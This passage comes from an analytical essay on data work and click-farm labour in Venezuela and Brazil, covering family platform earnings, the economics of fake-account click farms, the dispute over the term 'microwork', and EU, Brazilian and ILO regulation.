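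Julián Posada, a sociologist and information scientist at Yale, describes one such family in *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (2026), an extract from a new book. María, Rogelio and their two children had moved to Colombia, but returned to Venezuela when the parents lost their jobs because of the pandemic. Their 13-year-old son opened an account on the platform Hive and labelled street scenes on an old laptop of the kind the Chávez government gave to schoolchildren. He made 18 cents. His father made just over $2 on his first day, and soon all four were working. In December 2020 they earned $20 in one day. By the following summer they could no longer reach Hive's $5 minimum for a weekly withdrawal.

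The story also shows a weakness in surveys of individual workers. If relatives share an account or help each other with tasks, the earnings one person reports may come from the work of several people, including children.

The book, *Platform Extractivism* (2026), draws on 38 interviews with data workers, along with web traffic and the instructions that workers receive. Posada argues that platforms profit from inequalities with colonial roots, much as mining companies have done in the region. Tubaro and colleagues also see colonial patterns, but they add that the geography doesn't fit them neatly, since some Venezuelans work for sites based in Russia. The interviews can show how a household comes to depend on platforms and what happens when the pay drops, but they can't establish what share of workers are dependent.

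Posada's research is not an independent check on DiPLab's. In his interview with Hendrix (2026), *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, he calls Casilli his mentor and recalls winning a grant with Casilli and Tubaro. He chose Venezuela after another researcher, Florian Schmidt, noticed how much of the traffic to data-work sites came from there. Schmidt's analysis is separate evidence that the work was unusually common in Venezuela, but web traffic does not measure how much people relied on it.

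### Rivals who help each other

Although they competed for the same few tasks, Venezuelans were more likely than any other nationality in DiPLab's sample to talk to other data workers and to join online groups. A Facebook group that began in 2019 had 3,632 members by 2023. Members shared guides to the tasks and chatted about their lives while they waited for work. Some also shared scripts for getting around the 10% cap.

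Torres Cierpe and Tubaro (2025), in *Uninvited Protagonists*, sort these practices into resilience (roughly, getting by), reworking (bending the conditions in one's favour) and resistance (openly challenging them). They find plenty of resilience and reworking but less resistance. Workers drew on close relationships nearby, looser ones with people they knew only online, and some that mixed the two.

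The help made the work more bearable but gave workers little bargaining power. Torres Cierpe reported in 2024 that members of the groups did not discuss their working conditions or think of forming a union. The later article reports some resistance, which slightly qualifies that account. A strike would probably achieve little while so many others are waiting for the same tasks, and workers who break a platform's rules can lose their accounts and any money still in them.

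Gianna Williams and colleagues give a more positive account of the work in *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean*. They surveyed 100 Toloka workers in 16 countries, of whom 36% were Venezuelan and 24% Brazilian. Many took pride in the work, and 73% agreed that it had helped them become financially independent. Their families tended to respect the work, especially when it paid well. One worker's relatives took it more seriously when it paid almost as much as the worker's main job.

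Someone who depends on platform earnings to pay the electricity bill has reason both to be proud of them and to worry about losing them. The Toloka workers also seem to have been better off than DiPLab's Venezuelans. Most showed signs of being middle class, and 90% used the site only once or twice a week.

They were also lonelier. Most wanted contact with other workers, but only 22% had used technology to find it, and some thought their competitors cared about quick money, not quality. Williams and colleagues do not report Venezuelans' answers separately, so these results don't contradict DiPLab's finding that Venezuelans were unusually sociable.

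The paper says that 66% of women and 50% of men wanted more contact. In a sample split evenly between the sexes, that would make 58% overall, but the paper reports 64%. It also describes its five-point answer scale in two incompatible ways. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their sample of 100 people is not representative. The survey shows that some workers like this work, but it doesn't reliably measure how many.

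### Is AI now taking the work away?

DiPLab's Venezuelan surveys ended in 2022, before ChatGPT. More recent reports suggest that simple tasks are becoming scarce. A 2025 article in Rest of World, *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them*, follows Fuentes, a 35-year-old woman who has labelled data for Appen for a decade. She now relies on a WhatsApp group called "Task Hunters" to alert her to new tasks, and rushes to her computer to get them before others do. INET's *Venezuela: the hidden workforce behind oil, AI and a fragile nation*, published after Nicolás Maduro's fall from power, also reports that such jobs are hard to find, because AI increasingly generates its own training data and companies now want more specialised people to evaluate its output.

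The news agency AFP (2025) reported the reverse, that data work had "exploded" with generative AI. Its report features Oskarina Fuentes, a 35-year-old Venezuelan in Medellín, Colombia, who uses five platforms and earns 5 to 25 cents a task. An earlier Pulitzer Center article also features a Venezuelan data worker called Fuentes, and she is almost certainly the same woman, since her age and pay match too. Several news stories may rest on the experience of one person, who lives in Colombia, where the alternatives to platform work are different.

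Both claims about the market can be right, because demand for data work may be growing worldwide while the kind most Venezuelans did is shrinking. A company that needs doctors or programmers to judge a chatbot's answers has little use for someone with an old laptop and frequent power cuts, even if they have an engineering degree.

AI is not the only possible cause, though. María and Rogelio's pay collapsed in early 2021, and Remotasks Plus closed that April, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Companies were already cutting rates and ending programmes when plenty of people would work for less. Separating that from the effect of AI would require tracking the number of tasks and the pay for them over several years, and no study here does so for Venezuela. There is probably less simple work for Venezuelans than in 2020, but how much less, and how much of the fall is due to AI, is unknown.

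## How is this research linked to DigiLabour, and what policies do its authors propose?

DiPLab and LATRAPS, not DigiLabour, produced the Brazilian survey. DigiLabour is a separate research lab and newsletter on labour and technology. It began in Brazil and now operates from the University of Toronto, where its director, Rafael Grohmann, teaches media studies. DigiLabour's website lists none of the survey's three authors among its researchers.

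DiPLab and DigiLabour have exchanged talks and texts since at least 2020. *DigiLabour web seminar "The Last Mile of Inequality"* (2020) describes a talk Casilli gave on platform work and Covid-19 at Grohmann's invitation. A year later, Grohmann spoke at DiPLab's seminar, announced as *Parasite Platforms and Human Bots in Brazilian clickfarms* (2021). Grohmann's book of 38 interviews, *Os laboratórios do trabalho digital* (2021), opens with Casilli's. Viana Braz (2023) presented the survey's results in a DigiLabour article on 30 June 2023, eleven days after the report came out. Casilli wrote a chapter, *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for the *SAGE Handbook of Digital Labour*, which Grohmann edited with three colleagues.

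None of these is a joint study. The University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa and a University of Cambridge project on the history of AI funded DigiLabour's research on click farms. DiPLab's regular Brazilian partner is LATRAPS, and DiPLab (2024) describes a later webinar by Casilli and Viana Braz as a continuation of that partnership. DigiLabour mainly contributed its knowledge of click farms to the 2023 report, and Viana Braz and colleagues acknowledge DigiLabour by name.

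### How a click farm works

Grohmann, Aquino and colleagues (2022), in *Plataformas de fazendas de cliques* ("Click-farm platforms"), studied four Brazilian sites between October 2020 and January 2022. They observed the sites, followed WhatsApp and Facebook groups, watched YouTube channels that recruit workers, and interviewed some workers. Their description of the methods doesn't give the number of interviews.

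A client buys a package of followers, likes or comments. The platform splits the order into single actions and assigns them to workers by algorithm. Each worker performs the action from a social media account registered with the platform, which pays after checking that the action went through. Nearly all the clients Grohmann and colleagues found were Brazilian. Most were influencers, with a surprising number of personal trainers and CrossFit instructors, though the researchers warn that this sample was not statistically representative.

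One click farm platform paid workers R$0.01 per action until March 2021, when it cut the rate to R$0.006. Grohmann's *Animated videos on click farm* gives the rate as US$0.0013, while DigiLabour's web page *Click farm platforms* gives it as US$0.0012. The exchange rate probably explains the difference.

According to one platform's guidance, about 30 actions an hour, presumably per account, is safe from blocking. At that rate, a worker with one account would earn R$0.18 an hour, or about four US cents. To match the R$9.36 an hour that Viana Braz reports for Brazilians on Microworkers, a worker would need 52 accounts and would have to complete an action every 2.3 seconds.

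This is why workers create fake accounts, in some cases up to 200. The platforms officially forbid fakes, but they also publish tips for making accounts that social networks won't block. An account needs a human photo, a biography, at least 60 followers and four posts. One worker, afraid of being sued, used the names of celebrities or of relatives who had agreed to it. Others took faces from a website that generates them with AI.

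Workers also sell accounts to one another. In WhatsApp groups, an empty account cost around R$0.70, and one with a biography, 100 followers and five photos cost R$1.50. At R$0.006 an action, a buyer earns back the price of the better account after 250 actions, which take more than eight hours at the safe speed. If Instagram blocks the account before then, the buyer loses money. The platform also doesn't pay for actions from a blocked account, because it can't check them. One worker had lost over R$200 this way, the pay for at least 20,000 actions.

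Many workers eventually turn to bots, programs that do the clicking automatically from as many as 300 accounts. A program then does the job that the client bought as "real followers" and the platform assigned to a person. Bots don't always help much. In one Facebook group, a worker reported making R$2 a day by hand with seven accounts, and another R$3 with an automatic tool. The platforms have since started selling their own bots.

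When the rate fell in March 2021, workers organised what Grohmann and colleagues call Brazil's first click-farm strike. Some proposed unfollowing every client at once, so that the clients would complain. DigiLabour's dollar figures match the reduced rate, so the strike doesn't seem to have reversed the cut.

### Old informal work in a new form

Grohmann, Aquino and colleagues (2022), in *Click farm platforms*, an article on Brazil and Colombia, argue that these platforms renew much older forms of informal work. Their main example is reselling. In *Labor-atories of Digital Economies*, Grohmann (2025) notes that millions of Brazilian women were already reselling goods such as cosmetics in the 1990s. People who trade Instagram accounts in WhatsApp groups haggle in much the same way, and sellers recruit their customers as resellers. Grohmann connects this with *viração*, roughly "hustling", a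 Brazilian term for constantly moving between formal jobs, informal jobs and family businesses, and sometimes between legal and illegal work.

The argument matters for policy because it changes what platform work is compared with. One click-farm worker used to collect cans for a living and had no secure job to lose, whereas European debates often assume that platforms are eroding secure jobs. Some workers publicly thanked God and the platform for a full fridge, but others worked about 12 hours a day, and one felt she worked more than she would in a formal job.

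The evidence for the resale markets is good, since the researchers watched people buying and selling. The evidence about who the workers are is weaker. Grohmann writes that most are women, but the 2022 study reports mainly that women comment most in the online groups and more often run them. Women may be more active in the groups without being a majority of the workers.

### Is a paid "like" AI data work?

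Click farms differ from AI data work in who wants the result. A company developing face recognition pays for labels because it needs accurate ones, whereas an influencer pays for likes to look popular, and the social network whose algorithm might learn from those likes tries to block the accounts involved. Click-farm work is also open to people with little schooling, because the tasks are in Portuguese and can be done on a phone, which some workers borrow when they start.

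The two kinds of work overlap. The click farms that DiPLab's respondents on Microworkers used most often were GanharNoInsta and Dizu, both of which DigiLabour studied. Both kinds of work pay by the piece, and workers get nothing when a platform rejects or can't verify what they did.

DiPLab's researchers see a further overlap, because systems that recommend content use clicks as data. In the handbook chapter, Casilli makes a broader claim, that recommendation algorithms and search engines depend on the work of platform users generally, most of it unpaid. Fake likes that escape detection probably do affect what such systems recommend, but the information they add is false, since it indicates that a lot of people enjoy a certain trainer's videos. It seems a stretch to call this "training" in the same sense as labelling photographs.

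Grohmann's position appears to have changed. The 2022 study describes click farms as not exactly related to AI, but the 2025 article calls the people who work on them "data workers". Not everyone in this circle accepts Casilli's wider claim. Grohmann's interview book features Ursula Huws, a British labour scholar who, according to the introduction to her interview, criticises the idea that users work for social media companies.

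### The quarrel over "microwork"

According to Viana Braz and colleagues, the word "microwork" became popular in the late 2000s and early 2010s by analogy with microcredit, small loans for poor people without access to banks. Online tasks were supposed to do for employment what these loans would do for finance. Grohmann and Ludmila Costhek Abílio, another Brazilian researcher of platform work, want to move beyond the term. Viana Braz and colleagues acknowledge this but say they kept it for continuity with earlier research, including their own, and are working with others on a replacement.

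Their reply partly misses the objection. They write that the trouble with the word is not that it belittles the work, but that it carries a failed promise of development with "traces of colonialism". Yet belittling is exactly what Grohmann and colleagues had complained about a year earlier. In their view, platforms use such words to present the tasks as easy extra income that needs little skill, when work is never "micro" because it occupies the whole person. (They go on using the word themselves, and classify click farms as one type of microwork platform.)

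The group's later switch to the term "data work" addresses both complaints. The new term also includes employees of data-labelling firms, who are important to the policy argument. Whether it includes click-farm workers depends on whether a paid like counts as data.

### Regulating how AI is made

In the DigiLabour article, Viana Braz argues that debates on AI ethics start too late. They focus on problems that arise once a system is in use, such as biased decisions or loss of privacy, and treat these mostly as technical faults. They also tend to assume that the system really is automatic and overlook the people who prepared its data or who are quietly doing its job. Viana Braz and colleagues similarly criticize attempts to regulate AI and gig work in Brazil and Europe. They add that most of the benefits go to richer countries, while Brazil misses out on tax revenue.

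Viana Braz wants regulation to take account of badly paid workers in the Global South, recognise how much their conditions differ, especially within Latin America, and treat micro-work as a permanent part of AI production. This is a reasonable diagnosis, but it doesn't specify who would have to do what. The demands are fairly general principles, which is what Viana Braz criticises AI ethics for producing.

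The firms that employ data workers in Madagascar gave DiPLab's researchers reason to doubt that requiring platforms to employ their workers would be enough. Viana Braz gives the further example of Sama, a company that prepared data for OpenAI and, according to Time magazine, paid Kenyan workers between $1.32 and $2 an hour. The Brazilian average of $1.80, on a marketplace that doesn't employ its workers, falls within that range.

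These cases show that a contract doesn't guarantee good pay, but it can still provide notice of dismissal or sick leave, which marketplace workers lack. However, most of Bridi and Zanoni's respondents didn't want a contract. A law could in principle require some of what they wanted instead, such as pay for waiting time, without making anyone an employee.

### What Casilli proposed in Spain

On 23 May 2025, Casilli testified to Spain's Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, which the Ministry of Labour had set up. According to the committee's *Hearing Report* (2025), he proposed three kinds of response: pressing companies to meet ethical standards, as Fairwork (a project that rates platforms) and the Partnership on AI try to do; pressure from workers through unions, lawsuits and campaigns; and platforms owned by workers or communities. He did not think any of these would be enough alone.

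Casilli told the committee that Latin American workers produce data for Spanish companies in particular. He discussed the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which would make companies legally accountable for their supply chains, and suggested that Spain could take the lead in applying it. He also mentioned an ILO initiative that would require companies to disclose how many AI workers they use, what tasks those workers do and under what conditions.

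Part of the testimony is hard to reconcile with DiPLab's publications. According to the hearing report, workers in Madagascar in many cases received sugar, rice and beans instead of money. DiPLab's published research describes employees with contracts and performance bonuses. The food payments may come from a more informal part of the industry, but the hearing report doesn't explain this or give a number.

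Casilli also listed the failure to recognise workers' skills as a problem. The Brazilian survey gives this some support, since 72% of respondents with another job were in highly skilled occupations. Viana Braz and colleagues report that people also learn new skills online. To be useful, recognition would need something an employer could check, such as a certificate or a work record that workers keep after their account closes, but the hearing report doesn't propose one.

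Isolation is a practical obstacle to supporting worker groups. In *Digital Workers, Some More Effort If You Wish To Become A Class*, Casilli (2024) notes that drivers, couriers and content moderators have begun to build international networks. Huws observes in her interview that couriers can recognise one another in the street, while people who work online at home are isolated. She thinks that even successful unions would protect only an elite unless governments also established labour rights for everyone.

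Grohmann puts more hope in technology that workers run themselves, and is working with six collectives in Brazil and Argentina. These collectives are in technology and delivery, so the project doesn't directly test whether a cooperative could survive by labelling data. Such a cooperative would have to find clients willing to pay more than the marketplaces charge.

### Could due diligence reach someone on Microworkers?

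Due diligence works best where a large company buys from a supplier it can name. Grohmann cites a 2021 report by The Intercept that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, outsourced transcription to a Pakistani company, which subcontracted it to Brazilians at $0.70 an hour. Each link in this chain has a business relationship with the next, so a law could require ByteDance to ask its supplier who does the work and what they earn.

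On an open marketplace, the link between client and worker may last only two minutes. The client sees only an account and has no employer to inspect. The client may also be a start-up or a university team too small for the law to cover. Click farms are even harder for the law to reach because their customers can be individuals, such as a personal trainer buying followers, rather than multinationals.

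Working through the marketplace, which is itself a supplier, is more promising. It holds records of payments and rejected tasks, so a large client could insist on a minimum rate and on reasons for every rejection. That might help the many Brazilians who never learn why their work was rejected. But the client would need to buy enough work to have influence over the marketplace. The client could also protect itself by avoiding countries that look risky, and Venezuelans, whose share of tasks has already been capped, would probably suffer first.

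### What the laws cover

No company has to comply with the EU due diligence directive yet. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to delay compliance until July 2029 and to limit the directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. For foreign companies, the test is based on EU turnover. The directive could therefore apply to the largest buyers of data work, but not to most small clients on a marketplace. Member states also had to put a separate EU directive on platform work into national law by 2 December 2026. It covers work done inside the EU, so it doesn't protect someone working from Brazil or Venezuela for a European client.

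Artur, Freitas and Ramos (2025), in *Algorithms, labor and normative spaces*, find that collective labour concerns have had more success in European directives than in Brazil's debates on platforms and AI. Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's text treats AI that evaluates and manages workers as high-risk, which might help people whose tasks and ratings depend on an algorithm. But it mainly covers AI used on workers, not the working conditions of people who produce data for AI, a gap Viana Braz had pointed out the year before.

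The ILO's plans fit data workers better. In June 2025 its members backed a binding convention on platform work and an accompanying recommendation. The draft covered online tasks as well as driving and delivery, whether or not the worker is an employee, so it would include someone on Microworkers. However, a convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and the United States, where Microworkers and many of its competitors are based, has ratified very few.
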